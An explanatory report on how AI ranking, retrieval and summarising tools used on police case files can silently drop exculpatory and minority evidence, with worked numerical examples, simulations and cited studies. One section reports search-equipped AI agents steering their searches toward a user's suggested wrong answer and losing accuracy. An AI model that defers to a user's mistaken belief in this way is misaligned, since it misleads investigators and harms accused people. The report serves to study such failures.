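# How AI summaries and searches of case files can leave out exculpatory and minority evidence

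## What a silent omission is and why case files are prone to it

Police and prosecutors have begun to use software to read case files, which contain everything investigators gather on a case, such as statements, reports, messages, recordings and forensic results. In a large inquiry nobody has time to read the whole file, so search programs rank the documents and language models summarize them. A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and can read documents and write answers or summaries. Most people who use a summary read it instead of the source.

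Summaries can contain errors of commission and omission. In an error of commission, the summary adds to or alters what is in the source. For example, when Hertfordshire Constabulary in England tried out a tool that drafts witness statements, one draft described a woman as having average height and brown hair, although nobody in the interview had described her. This kind of invention is usually called a "hallucination". *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) takes the example from an evaluation of the trial. In an error of omission, the summary leaves out information in the source that matters to the reader's purpose.

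Researchers have paid far more attention to hallucination than to omission. Reiter, in *Dont ignore omissions!*, searched the papers of two 2025 conferences on language technology and found 160 that mentioned hallucination and one that mentioned omission. Yet omissions may well be more common. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians checked 147 AI-written summaries of patient charts and flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. It also cites a more even result for emergency department summaries, of which 47% contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations.

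A careful reader can check an invented hair color against the interview, but to notice a missing alibi, someone has to go through the source, decide what mattered, and then check whether the summary includes it. The omission is silent because nothing in the summary points to it. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out that every sentence in a summary can have support in the source while the summary as a whole lacks a decision or qualification on which the source's meaning depends.

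Faithfulness and coverage measure these faults separately. Faithfulness is the share of a summary's statements that the source supports, and coverage is the share of the source's relevant facts that the summary keeps. A summary can score perfectly on faithfulness and very badly on coverage.

Coverage depends on which facts count as relevant, and so on salience, which is how important a fact appears to the person or system selecting the content. Lin and colleagues define the salience of a sentence in a hospital record as the probability that a clinician would include its content in the summary, and an omission as a high-salience sentence that the summary does not cover. They estimate this probability from summaries that clinicians wrote. That seems a reasonable standard in a hospital, since the people who read a chart mostly want the same thing from it. But a detective preparing a charge and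 a lawyer defending the accused want different things from a case file, and a salience score learned from old police summaries would presumably reflect what the police considered important.

### Kinds of evidence, and the case of John Brady

Incriminating evidence supports the case against the accused, while exculpatory evidence points away from guilt or reduces it. The U.S. Department of Justice tells its prosecutors to disclose, among other things, information that is inconsistent with any element of a charged crime or that establishes a recognized defense. Impeachment evidence weakens the credibility of a prosecution witness, such as a past lie or an earlier, different account of the same events. Los Angeles County's *Legal Policies Manual* (2020) calls both exculpatory and impeachment evidence "favorable," as does this report.

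Minority evidence is an account or fact found in few of the sources, whichever side it helps. A lone eyewitness's account is minority evidence whether the witness identifies the accused or another man.

One statement in John Brady's case was both favorable to him and in the minority. The Marshall Project's *An Odd, Almost Senseless Series of Events* (2018) recounts that in June 1958 Brady and a friend, Donald Boblit, planned to rob a bank in Maryland and needed a reliable car. They waylaid William Brooks, whom Brady knew, to take his car, and Brooks was killed. Boblit gave the police five statements in his first week in custody. In four, he blamed Brady for the killing. In the fifth, he admitted that he had hit Brooks with a shotgun and strangled him.

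Before the trial, Brady's lawyer asked for Boblit's statements. The prosecutor handed over four and withheld the fifth. Brady had admitted taking part in the crime, so his lawyer asked the jury only to spare his life because he had not done the killing. The jury did not spare him, and the judge sentenced him to death. After Boblit's confession came to light, Maryland's highest court ruled in *Brady v. State* (1961), in an opinion by Brune, that the state should have produced the confession or at least told the defense it existed. The court ordered a new trial on punishment only. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that order and established the disclosure rule named after Brady. Brady left prison on parole in 1974.

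The prosecutor knowingly held back the statement, and no software was involved, but the five statements show how easily a summary could omit exculpatory evidence. "Boblit repeatedly told police that Brady killed Brooks" is true, but it leaves out the one statement that might have kept Brady off death row. Even a summary that included this fifth statement could mislead. According to the passage that the U.S. Supreme Court quoted from the Maryland opinion, Boblit also said in it that Brady wanted to strangle Brooks, while Boblit would rather have shot him. A faithful one-line summary of the confession could make it sound like more evidence against Brady.

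### A robbery file with 200 facts

An invented example shows how the measures work. A robbery file holds 200 facts, of which 120 are incriminating, 10 are favorable to the defendant and 70 are neutral. A language model writes a summary that keeps 80 of the 200 facts.

| | In the file | In the summary | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating facts | 120 | 60 | 50% |
| Favorable facts | 10 | 1 | 10% |
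| Neutral facts | 70 | 19 | 27% |
| All facts | 200 | 80 | 40% |

All 80 statements are true, so faithfulness is 100%. The coverage gap is favorable coverage minus incriminating coverage:

10% − 50% = −40 percentage points

A gap of zero means both kinds of fact survive at the same rate, and a negative gap means favorable facts survive at a lower rate.

The overall figure of 40% barely reflects this. With the rest of the summary unchanged, overall coverage would be 44.5% if it had kept all ten favorable facts and 39.5% if it had kept none. Including the entire defense case would therefore raise coverage by only five percentage points over leaving it out completely.

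The coverage gap has two weaknesses. It counts every fact equally, so omitting an alibi affects it no more than omitting a remark about the street lighting. It also varies widely when there are few favorable facts, since each one here changes it by ten points. A random selection of 80 of the 200 facts would include at most one favorable fact about 4% of the time. A single summary like this one is therefore reason to suspect a tool, but it takes many summaries to show a consistent pattern.

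### Three claims that people run together

Someone who complains that AI summaries leave things out may mean any of these:

- Summaries drop much of what is in the source.
- Summaries drop rare facts more often than common ones.
- Summaries drop facts favorable to the accused more often than other facts.

Almost by definition, a summary leaves out much of its source. The robbery summary omits 120 facts, but this is a problem only if some of them mattered to the reader.

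A small example shows how a summary can leave out a rare fact. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) describes three customer messages, two about booking a train ticket and one about canceling a ticket and getting a refund. The generated summary reads "Questions about booking train tickets." It describes what most of the messages have in common, so it omits the refund request even though nobody meant to exclude it.

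*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested something similar on public opinion. Eighteen language models summarized 1,000 written opinions on tariff policy and another 1,000 on how AI changes life. A program trained on human ratings scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. Every model's summaries were less representative of people who thought that most Americans disagreed with them, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Opinions that a statistical method identified as unusual in content scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average. The difference for random groups of the same relative size was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the result. The gaps are small, the scoring program agrees only moderately with human raters, and opinions about tariffs are very different from witness statements, but the direction of the gaps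 is consistent with the claim about rare facts.

Now suppose that this claim is true of some summarizing tool and that the tool has no leaning toward either side. Call a fact common if several documents in the robbery file repeat it and rare if only one contains it. Let the tool keep 60% of common facts and 10% of rare ones, whomever they help. Let 96 of the 120 incriminating facts be common, along with 24 of the 70 neutral ones, and let all ten favorable facts be rare. On average the summary will then hold:

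- incriminating: 0.6 × 96 + 0.1 × 24 = 60
- favorable: 0.1 × 10 = 1
- neutral: 0.6 × 24 + 0.1 × 46 = 19

These are the numbers in the table. The entire gap of −40 points comes from a rule that ignores which side a fact supports. Under such a rule, the coverage gap equals the difference between the two keep rates times the difference between the share of favorable facts that are common and the share of incriminating facts that are common. Here that is 0.5 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.4.

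Why nine of the ten facts are missing makes no difference to the accused, but it matters to anyone trying to fix the tool. In this file, rare incriminating facts also survive at 10%, so the gap between the two sides disappears when rare facts are compared with rare facts. An instruction to treat both sides equally would do nothing here, because the tool already does. If rare incriminating facts survived at 30% while rare favorable ones stayed at 10%, the tool would be favoring incriminating facts as well as neglecting rare ones.

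The argument depends on favorable facts being rarer than incriminating ones, which is a plausible guess for real case files. Once the police have a suspect, the account against that person tends to appear in the arrest report, each officer's statement and the interview, while an alibi may appear only in one relative's statement. Calder and colleagues note that officers who attended the same incident often write formulaic and similar statements, which would add to the repetition. *AI Suppression* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2026) treats it as plausible that incriminating documents outnumber favorable ones and share few features with them, but it uses artificial files and doesn't estimate how often the problem arises in practice. In some files, incriminating evidence is surely the rarer kind. If five friends give the same alibi and one stranger identifies the accused, the same neutral rule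 would tend to drop the stranger's identification.

### Where a fact can drop out

Facts can be lost from a case at other points besides the summary. Calder and colleagues list 15 tasks for which police in England and Wales could use language models within about five years. Forces are already trying out many of these uses.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Community policing (1) | Answering officers' questions about policy |
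| Intelligence (5) | Summarizing reports; summarizing graphics; summarizing video; searching video for a person or object; redacting text, images or video |
| Investigation (8) | Transcribing interviews; translating them; suggesting interview questions; drafting witness statements; generating key words; finding passages where statements corroborate each other; listing points to prove that a statement does not address; filling in risk assessments |
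| Charging (1) | Writing the police report that summarizes the case for the charging decision |

Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues describe four uses in more detail in *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, a policy brief from the British research project PROBabLE Futures. The project held a workshop in November 2025 with the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council. Participants tried tools for translating and transcribing an audio file from a suspect's phone, transcribing an interview with a vulnerable victim, and summarizing body-worn video of a public order incident. They also tried a chatbot that answers questions about a case file for an officer taking over an investigation. Calder and Oswald worked on both documents, so the brief is not independent support for the list. It does show that these uses are close to practice, and the Home Office has announced a national center, PoliceAI,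 that should speed up their spread.

Evidence can be lost as early as the transcription of a recording. A tool not trained on a local dialect may garble or skip the word for a person or a drug. Calder and colleagues add that a model's built-in safeguards may remove profanity, even where the exact words help to prove the offense. A transcript with high overall accuracy can still omit something important. One workshop participant remarked that the missing 5% of a transcript could be the difference between a confession and something innocuous.

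Searches can also leave out evidence. American prosecutors use ranking software that learns from reviewers' labels which documents to show first, and a document unlike any the reviewers have labeled may stay at the bottom of the ranking. Video search can miss frames too, though Calder and colleagues reasonably argue that finding some frames may be better than finding none when a manual search would take weeks.

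At the summary stage, what gets left out depends largely on the task. A tool that looks for passages where witnesses corroborate each other will omit a witness who contradicts them, even if it works perfectly, and an officer who reads only its output will not learn that the contradiction exists. In the handover case, the chatbot's answers will also depend on what the officer thought to ask. Workshop participants also worried that what a model treats as important may differ from what experienced officers would pick out.

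Summaries are then used to produce other summaries. If a second tool condensed the robbery summary and kept common and rare facts at the same rates as before, about 35 of the 120 incriminating facts would remain, and there would be a 90% chance that none of the ten favorable facts did. Calder and colleagues call this "tool chaining" and warn that nobody may be able to tell afterwards where chaining occurred, especially across organizations. Their example is a police case summary that the court relies on at sentencing after a guilty plea. They are concerned there with invented evidence, but an omission would be passed on in the same way, and there would be no trial at which a witness might mention the missing fact. Guilty pleas resolve 73% of cases in the magistrates' courts and 61% in the Crown Court.

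Finally, the human reader may not catch the error. A participant in Ogbonna and colleagues' workshop warned that an officer who inherits an error at handover may simply pass it on. The defense has every reason to look for favorable facts that the police missed, but it can find them only if it opens the files. Braun (2026), in *Data Show that Many Defense Attorneys Skip Reviewing Discovery Evidence*, reports from a study with Jenia Iontcheva Turner and Ronald Wright that many American defense attorneys never review the evidence that prosecutors give them.

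## How search and ranking software can leave favorable documents unread

A seized phone or email account can hold more documents than a prosecution team has time to read. American prosecutors regularly use the kind of ranking software mentioned above, known as technology-assisted review, to handle this. Reviewers work down the ranked list and stop when the remaining documents seem irrelevant. A document near the bottom may go unread, in which case it can't appear in any summary of what the reviewers found.

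### How continuous active learning works

A common form of technology-assisted review is continuous active learning. Hartline and colleagues describe the steps:

1. The software picks a first batch of documents, either at random or with a keyword search.
2. Reviewers read the batch and label each document positive (wanted) or negative.
3. The software fits a classifier, which is a rule for telling positive documents from negative ones, to all the labels so far.
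4. It scores every unread document with the classifier and moves the likeliest positives to the top of the list.
5. Reviewers label the next batch from the top, and the software fits a new classifier.
6. The review stops when several batches in a row contain nothing positive.

The simplest classifier is a straight line. Suppose the software describes each document with two numbers, such as how often it mentions the suspect and how often it mentions the crime. Each document is then a point on a graph, and the software finds the line that best separates the positive documents from the negative ones. Documents rank higher the farther they are from the line on the positive side. Real tools use many more numbers per document.

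To find the positive documents with as little wasted reading as possible, the software always shows reviewers the ones with the highest scores. (A program meant to learn the difference between positive and negative would show them borderline documents instead.) Choosing by highest score works well only for documents that resemble ones already labeled positive.

### Eleven simulated searches

To see what this does to favorable evidence, Hartline and colleagues generated artificial case files and ran continuous active learning on them. Each file has 1,600 documents, and each document is a point on a plane. There are 500 incriminating documents (the set P), either 100 or 10 favorable ones (the set D), and the rest are irrelevant. Documents of the same kind form a cloud around a center. The simulations cover four risks:

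- Asymmetric labeling: reviewers label only incriminating documents positive. They might forget to label favorable ones, lack permission to, or not know the defense's theory well enough to recognize them.
- Asymmetric rate: favorable documents are so much rarer than incriminating ones that the first batch may contain none.
- Incompatible classification: the classifier can pick out either kind of document on its own, but not both at once.
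- Asymmetric classification: favorable documents are harder to pick out even on their own. An alibi, a witness's old lie and another man's confession may have nothing in common.

The article uses four kinds of file. In the "separable" file, a single line can separate both the incriminating and the favorable documents from the irrelevant ones. The "rare" file is similar but has only 10 favorable documents. In the "inseparable" file, no single line can make that separation. In the last file, which this report calls "scattered," the favorable documents form three separate clouds around the irrelevant ones. A combined search uses one classifier to look for incriminating and favorable documents together, while separate searches use one classifier for each type.

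| Run | File | Method | What the search did with the favorable documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Separable | Combined, with only incriminating documents labeled positive | Missed them |
| S2 | Separable | Combined | Found them, but more slowly than the incriminating ones |
| S3 | Rare | Combined | Missed them all |
| S4 | Rare | Separate | Found them soon after random selection turned up the first |
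| S5 | Inseparable | Combined | Left most unread until after it had found all the incriminating ones |
| S6 | Inseparable | Combined, multicalibration | Found them early, with much irrelevant reading |
| S7 | Inseparable | Separate | Found them before it had found all the incriminating ones |
| S8 | Scattered | Separate | Couldn't find them all without much irrelevant reading |
| S9 | Scattered | Combined, multicalibration | Found many early, then stalled |
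| S10 | Inseparable | Combined, support vector machine | Found them, but more slowly than the incriminating ones |
| S11 | Scattered | Combined, support vector machine | Found them, but more slowly than the incriminating ones |

S1 and S2 use the same file, the easiest of the four, and differ only in the labels. The search in S1 still missed the favorable documents because the labels led the software to treat them as junk.

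In S3, the first batch contained no favorable documents, so the classifier learned to recognize only incriminating ones, even though the reviewers would have labeled a favorable document positive. The separate search in S4 solved this problem, but only after random selection had found a first favorable document to learn from.

S5 did badly on the inseparable file because it had to use a single line to separate both the incriminating and the favorable documents from the irrelevant ones. The center of the irrelevant cloud is 4.1 units from the center of each of the other two clouds, but only 2.1 from the straight line joining their centers. Each cloud has a standard deviation of 1. A line that separates just one of the two clouds from the irrelevant documents can therefore leave as little as 2% of each on the wrong side, while a line that keeps both clouds on the same side, and treats them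 equally, leaves about 14%. Because there are five times as many incriminating documents as favorable ones, the best single line will leave a smaller share of the incriminating documents on the wrong side. Reviewers who stop when the incriminating documents run out miss most of the favorable ones, and those who continue must read many irrelevant documents. S7 avoids this compromise by using a separate line for each kind of document.

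Separate searches fail in S8 because one line can't capture three clouds. Multicalibration is more flexible and can search for several unrelated kinds of document at once. It uses many simple rules to split the file into groups, calculates the share of labeled documents in each group that are positive, and sends reviewers to the groups with the highest share. In S6 and S9 it found favorable documents faster than incriminating ones, but it required reading more irrelevant documents. (The article's chart captions give the opposite order for these two runs, but its main text and general discussion support this one.) In S9, progress on the favorable documents then stalled for a while, which could lead reviewers to stop too soon. Running multicalibration separately for each kind of document removed the stall.

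A support vector machine projects the documents into a space with more dimensions and divides them there, which can have the same effect as drawing a curve on the original sheet. In S10 and S11, it did about as well as the straight line did on the easy file in S2.

That result is a reason to worry less about some of the failures above, because support vector machines have been a standard way to classify text for decades and a well-known version of continuous active learning uses them. Those failures may be due more to drawing straight lines on a flat sheet than to anything commercial software does. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether modern methods can separate the documents in any given case, and that separate searches will have limited benefit if they can. But a better classifier doesn't help in S1 or S3, where it has no favorable example to learn from. They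 conclude that asymmetric labeling and asymmetric rate are likely to remain risks in most uses of continuous active learning, which seems right.

The simulations show that favorable documents can go missing in this way, but they do not measure how often. Hartline and colleagues did not test commercial tools, and they argue that with real files and secret algorithms it would be hard to tell what had caused a failure. They also left out files in which favorable and incriminating evidence overlap heavily, where they expect little risk.

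### Twenty favorable documents among 100,000

An invented case gives a sense of the numbers in a larger file. It has 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 are incriminating and 20 are favorable. The software picks a first batch of 200 at random, so each document has a 0.2% chance of being in it. The chances of missing every document of one kind are:

- all 20 favorable documents: 0.998²⁰ ≈ 96%
- all 1,000 incriminating documents: 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

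About five times in six, then, the software starts with at least one incriminating example and no favorable one.

Suppose the review eventually finds all 1,000 incriminating documents and none of the 20 favorable ones. Its recall, the share of all the wanted documents that it finds, is 1,000 / 1,020, or 98%. Most lawyers would be very happy with that figure, but recall for the favorable documents alone is zero.

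Reviewers can also check a random sample of the documents they haven't read. If they have read little besides the incriminating ones, about 99,000 remain. The probability that a sample of 1,500 contains none of the 20 favorable documents is (1 − 1,500/99,000)²⁰, or about 74%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewers would have to read about 13,800. Even finding one might not alarm them, because one relevant document in 1,500 suggests that very few of the unread documents are relevant.

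Hartline and colleagues recommend that prosecutors run separate searches for favorable documents. They also argue that courts should let analysts label favorable documents positive while sorting seized data into what a warrant covers and what it doesn't, even if the Constitution forbids a separate search for such documents. They recommend that prosecutors' offices buy tools with flexible classifiers, and they argue that prosecutors should be liable for any material favorable evidence they hold and fail to disclose, whether or not anyone knew it was there.

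It describes the three practical steps as easy enough to adopt now, without waiting for studies of real cases. That is convincing for labeling and probably for procurement. The work a separate search takes depends on how hard it is to find a first example. A reviewer drawing documents at random would reach the first favorable one after an average of about 146 documents in the simulated rare file and about 4,760 in the invented case. Starting with a keyword search, for instance for the name of the bar where the accused claims to have been, would take less work, but prosecutors can only do that if they know what the accused claims.

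### Document review by language models

Some review tools now use a language model instead of a classifier that learns from labels. According to Relativity's *aiR for Review* documentation, the user writes criteria, and the model judges each document against them separately, without learning from earlier documents. This removes the problem of the first batch. If the criteria describe alibis, the model could in principle pick out the only alibi in 100,000 documents without having seen another. If they describe only evidence of guilt, the tool has the same fault as the labels in S1. Reading documents one at a time can also miss evidence whose relevance depends on another document, such as a parking receipt that looks irrelevant until another document gives the time of the robbery.

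The law firm Redgrave compared this language model tool with Relativity's active learning on 45,004 real documents from opioid litigation. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 and judged 73 relevant. The tool had found 88% of these, and active learning had found 64%. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, predicted that vendors would soon use these figures in their sales presentations.

But the test treated the two methods differently, as Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, point out. A document counted as found by active learning only if a human reviewer also labeled it relevant, whereas the language model's choices counted without any human check. Under the same rule for both, recall looks like this:

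| | Human reviewers have the last word | Software has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 59.5% | 88% |
| Active learning | 64% | 97% |

The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because active learning had by then put forward 34,409 of the 45,004 documents. Cormack and Grossman also tested their own version, which roughly matched the language model after training on labels for only 2,000 documents. They helped develop continuous active learning, so they have some stake in the result.

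Much of the gap in the original comparison came from the human reviewers, who rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant. The expert rejected 61% of the documents that the reviewers had accepted. Cormack and Grossman note that this much disagreement is normal between professional reviewers, and that both sides can be reasonable. Still, a person who checks the software's choices can remove relevant documents as well as irrelevant ones.

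None of these figures measures how well either method finds favorable documents, because the study tested for relevance in general. The recall estimates are also based on just 73 relevant documents, so the margin of error for the language model's 88% runs from 78% to 94%. If 2% of relevant documents were favorable, as in the invented case, only one or two of those 73 would be favorable.

### How a chatbot chooses what to read

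Reading an entire case file afresh for every question would be slow and expensive, so chatbots commonly use retrieval-augmented generation. The software cuts the documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages about similar things get similar lists. It does the same with the user's question. The software then ranks the passages by their similarity to the question and gives the top few to a language model, which writes the answer. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

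similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the list for the question and d is the list for the passage. The value is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose an officer asks, "What evidence is there that Daniel Reed robbed the shop?" and the search software passes the top five passages to a language model. The arrest report, two officers' statements, the shopkeeper's account and the police interview all mention Reed, the robbery and the shop. His sister's statement reads, "Danny was at mine until midnight watching the football." It uses a nickname and mentions neither the robbery nor the shop, so it could rank sixth. The language model would then never receive it, and could truthfully report that nothing in the passages points away from Reed.

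This example is invented. No study in this area has measured how often retrieval misses an alibi in a real case file, but several have measured tendencies that could cause such a miss.

Embedding models match topics much better than they match sides. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested three models on finding arguments that either supported or attacked a given claim. Even with the best model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the results were on the right topic but the wrong side. Removing words such as "attacking" from the request barely changed the similarity scores. Adding a reranker, a slower model that reads the request and each passage together, lowered the error only to 38.5%. Training the embedding model on opposing arguments cut it to 2%. On another set of arguments, though, this training raised the share of results that took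 the right side on the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%.

An officer who asks such a system for evidence that Reed is innocent may therefore get plenty of evidence that he is guilty. The same weakness should also help Reed, because "Reed did not rob the shop" is on the same topic as "Reed robbed the shop," so a question about his guilt should retrieve flat denials fairly well. The favorable evidence most at risk of being missed is probably about something else, such as an evening at a sister's flat, another man's movements or a witness's old lie.

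Medical researchers have a similar problem when they look for studies that contradict a claim. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) describes contradicting evidence as rare and worded differently from supporting evidence, so it uses a separate, deeper search for it, with 1,000 candidate documents instead of 100. It searches by keyword because phrases like "no evidence of" are easier to match exactly than by similarity. *MOLDCAST* (2026) cites earlier work in which retrieving supporting and refuting evidence separately improved recall in fact-checking. Searching separately is close to Hartline and colleagues' advice to run two searches, although it comes from a different kind of software.

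*Contradictions in Context* (2025) reports that the largest group of highly contradictory medical documents had only moderate relevance scores, between 0.2 and 0.4. A system that passes on only the top few results could miss them. But most of the documents with the lowest contradiction scores fell in the same range, so the finding may only reflect where documents generally score.

The form of a passage also affects its ranking. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* that embedding-based search favors passages that are short, state the key fact near the beginning, repeat names and match the query's spelling. They then tested several of these preferences together. For each of 250 questions, they paired a document that repeated the name in the question but lacked the answer with one that contained the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences.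 Each of the eight search models they tested ranked the document with the answer higher in at most 8% of cases. The documents were built to be difficult, so this figure doesn't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary searches. But an arrest report that repeats the suspect's full name has some of the features these models favor, while a long statement that mentions "Danny" once, near the end, has few of them.

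In *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026), simple rewording of the question before the search reduced all four of these preferences. The preference for short passages remained the strongest. Its test statistic fell from 15.57 to 6.62, still above the threshold of about 2 that indicates a detectable bias.

Embedding models also favor passages whose answers match what they learned in training. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, compared passages that were identical except for the answer they gave to a factual question. In all eight models tested, the stronger the model's existing bias toward one answer over another, the more it favored the passage with that answer (correlations of 0.21 to 0.52). The correlation was weaker but still positive when the passage with that answer didn't address the question. A model's training data won't show who robbed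 a particular corner shop, but for a notorious case it may well include newspaper articles that name the suspect.

### Questions that assume the answer

People tend to choose search terms that fit what they already believe, and search engines then return results that fit the terms. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, call this the narrow search effect. It also occurred with chatbots. According to Tulane University, where Leung works, users came away with stronger beliefs in line with their question even though the answers often briefly mentioned opposing views. Leung and Urminsky found that prompting people to correct for narrow searches did little, but changing the software to return broader results made people more willing to update their beliefs. Scientific American reports that participants rated the broader results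 as just as useful. The participants were not detectives, whose professional duties might make some difference. But if the finding carries over, changing the search tool will help the accused more than training detectives to be open-minded.

Language models now also run searches themselves. These systems, called agents, write a query, read the results and use them to decide what to search for next. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (2026) warns that in legal review one early misclassification can affect hundreds of later decisions without anyone noticing.

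Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested what happens when the user starts by suggesting a wrong answer. They built fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 very short documents, some supporting the right answer and some a wrong one. In one condition, the agent received only a question, such as who wrote a certain book of tables. In the other, the user also said they believed a particular person (the wrong one) was the author but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check.

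This mild suggestion reduced the share of searches that turned up any evidence for the right answer by 55.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 41 points for its GPT-5.6 Sol. Their accuracy fell by 43.5 and 42 points. The suggestion had no detectable effect on three of Anthropic's models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5). Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 turned up the contrary evidence about as often as they did without the suggestion. The share of trials in which they opened it fell by only 1 to 7 points, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 22 points.

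The order of search results also affected the models' answers. When the search tool listed a document supporting the wrong answer first and one supporting the right answer second, nine of the ten models adopted the wrong answer 7.6 to 66 points more often than when the order was reversed. Missing responses made the tenth model's result unreliable. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

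Part of the effect of a wrong suggestion may come from how keyword search works. An agent given a name tends to put it in its query, and the search in this experiment returned documents containing that name. Xiao and Yu can't separate this from a preference for evidence that confirms the suggestion. The distinction hardly matters for a case file, since an investigator who suspects Reed will search for "Reed," and the document that clears him may name somebody else instead.

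Xiao and Yu also told the agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis before answering. Accuracy rose by 23 points for Qwen3-Next and by 30 for GLM-5. MiniMax M2.5 opened contrary evidence more often under the same instruction, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

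## What language models leave out when they summarize

Even if a search finds the sister's statement, the language model that summarizes the file may leave it out, because it has to condense a long text. Researchers have measured what summaries of court opinions, scientific papers, public consultations and coding sessions leave out. Their results show which kinds of fact are at risk of being omitted, but the percentages would probably be different for police files.

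### How much goes missing from court opinions

To count omissions, a researcher needs a list of what a summary should have included. In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2026) made such lists for 1,049 Canadian court cases in which people had marked the sentences that state a legal issue, a reason for the decision or a conclusion. These sentences make up less than 8% of the opinions but two-thirds of the experts' summaries. A language model split the important ones into single facts. A second model then labeled each fact as covered, missing or misstated in a given summary.

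One of their examples is a summary of an opinion about a warrant to search a house:

| | Facts kept | Facts lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | There was a warrant | The search was for weapons; the case involved an attempted robbery | 1/3 |
| Reason | The test involved "reasonable grounds" | The judge applied a test; a justice of the peace applied it | 1/3 |
| Conclusion | There was substantial compliance with the law; the court upheld the warrant | None | 1 |

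The summary's overall score is the average of the three, or about 0.56. Someone who reads the summary learns that the court upheld the warrant, but not what crime the police were investigating.

Elaraby and Litman tested eight models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral families, all small enough to run on modest hardware. The best, Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 0.725 across all the cases, compared with 0.98 for the experts' summaries. The experts' score is probably high partly because their summaries seem to define which arguments count as important. Depending on the model, the summaries omitted 28% to 47% of the important facts and misstated only 3% to 6%. This comparison somewhat understates false statements, because the labeling starts from facts in the opinion and wouldn't catch an invention unrelated to any of them.

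The models did much better on 40 computer graphics articles, where the best model scored about 0.80 and the human summaries scored 0.81 to 0.84. Nearly three-quarters of the text in those articles contains some part of an argument, so almost any summary will include parts of arguments. In the court opinions, the important sentences are scattered through thousands of words of other material. A case file is probably more like the opinions in this respect, and no judge has put its material in order.

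Larger models generally covered more, although Qwen's 14B model did no better than its 7B model on the full set of cases. The study doesn't test the much larger models that companies now sell, which would very likely score above 0.725.

### Longer files and summaries of the same length

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, gave five models between 2 and 10 news articles or conversations and asked for every point about a particular subtopic. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B. As the number of documents rose, the models generally found a smaller share of the relevant points, while the share of their output that was wrong or irrelevant hardly changed for most of them. Much of the loss seems to have occurred because the models' lists did not grow as fast as the number of relevant points in the documents.

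More recent evidence comes from software that summarizes its own records. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a long session nears that limit, the software replaces the session so far with a summary and continues from there. Programmers call this compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserted instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" into long sessions and checked whether the summaries kept them. In one set of sessions, about 90% of the instructions survived at a session length of about 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The share fell as the sessions grew to 100,000 tokens, while the summaries stayed about the same length.

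Ten times as much text therefore had to be summarized in the same space. The same would happen with a police tool that always writes two pages. The summary of the invented robbery file kept 80 of 200 facts. If the file held 2,000 facts and the summary still had room for only 80, average coverage would fall from 40% to 4%, and coverage of the rarer facts would presumably be even lower.

### Facts in the middle

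Language models tend to use material in the middle of a long input less than material at either end. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, used six collections of documents to look for this pattern in summaries by eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B. For each summary sentence, they found the document that best supported it and scored the strength of that support.

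On four of the six collections, most models' summaries were more faithful to the first and last documents than to those in the middle, so a graph of faithfulness against position is U-shaped. The graph was closer to a straight line for conflicting news articles, where the prompt explicitly asked the model to combine the documents. On the collection with the longest inputs, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did worse on the middle documents, but Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on them.

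By design, this method does not measure coverage, so the U-shaped pattern shows where summaries distort their sources and is only indirect evidence of where they omit things.

Wan and colleagues also rearranged the documents to put the most important ones at the beginning, in the middle or at the end, and had GPT-4o summarize them again. Its faithfulness scores, in percent, were:

| Documents | Important ones first | In the middle | Last |
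|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Short scientific texts | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Long scientific papers | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Medical papers | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| 100 documents, about 88,000 words | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Putting the important documents in the middle gave the worst results in only two of the five collections, and slightly the best results for both kinds of long paper. The large effect is in the last row, where moving the important documents from the beginning to the end raised faithfulness by 22 points. Wan and colleagues suggest that models concentrate on the end of very long inputs. The collection in that row is also the closest in size to a real case file. If the same pattern holds for case files, early documents, such as witnesses' first accounts, would be most at risk.

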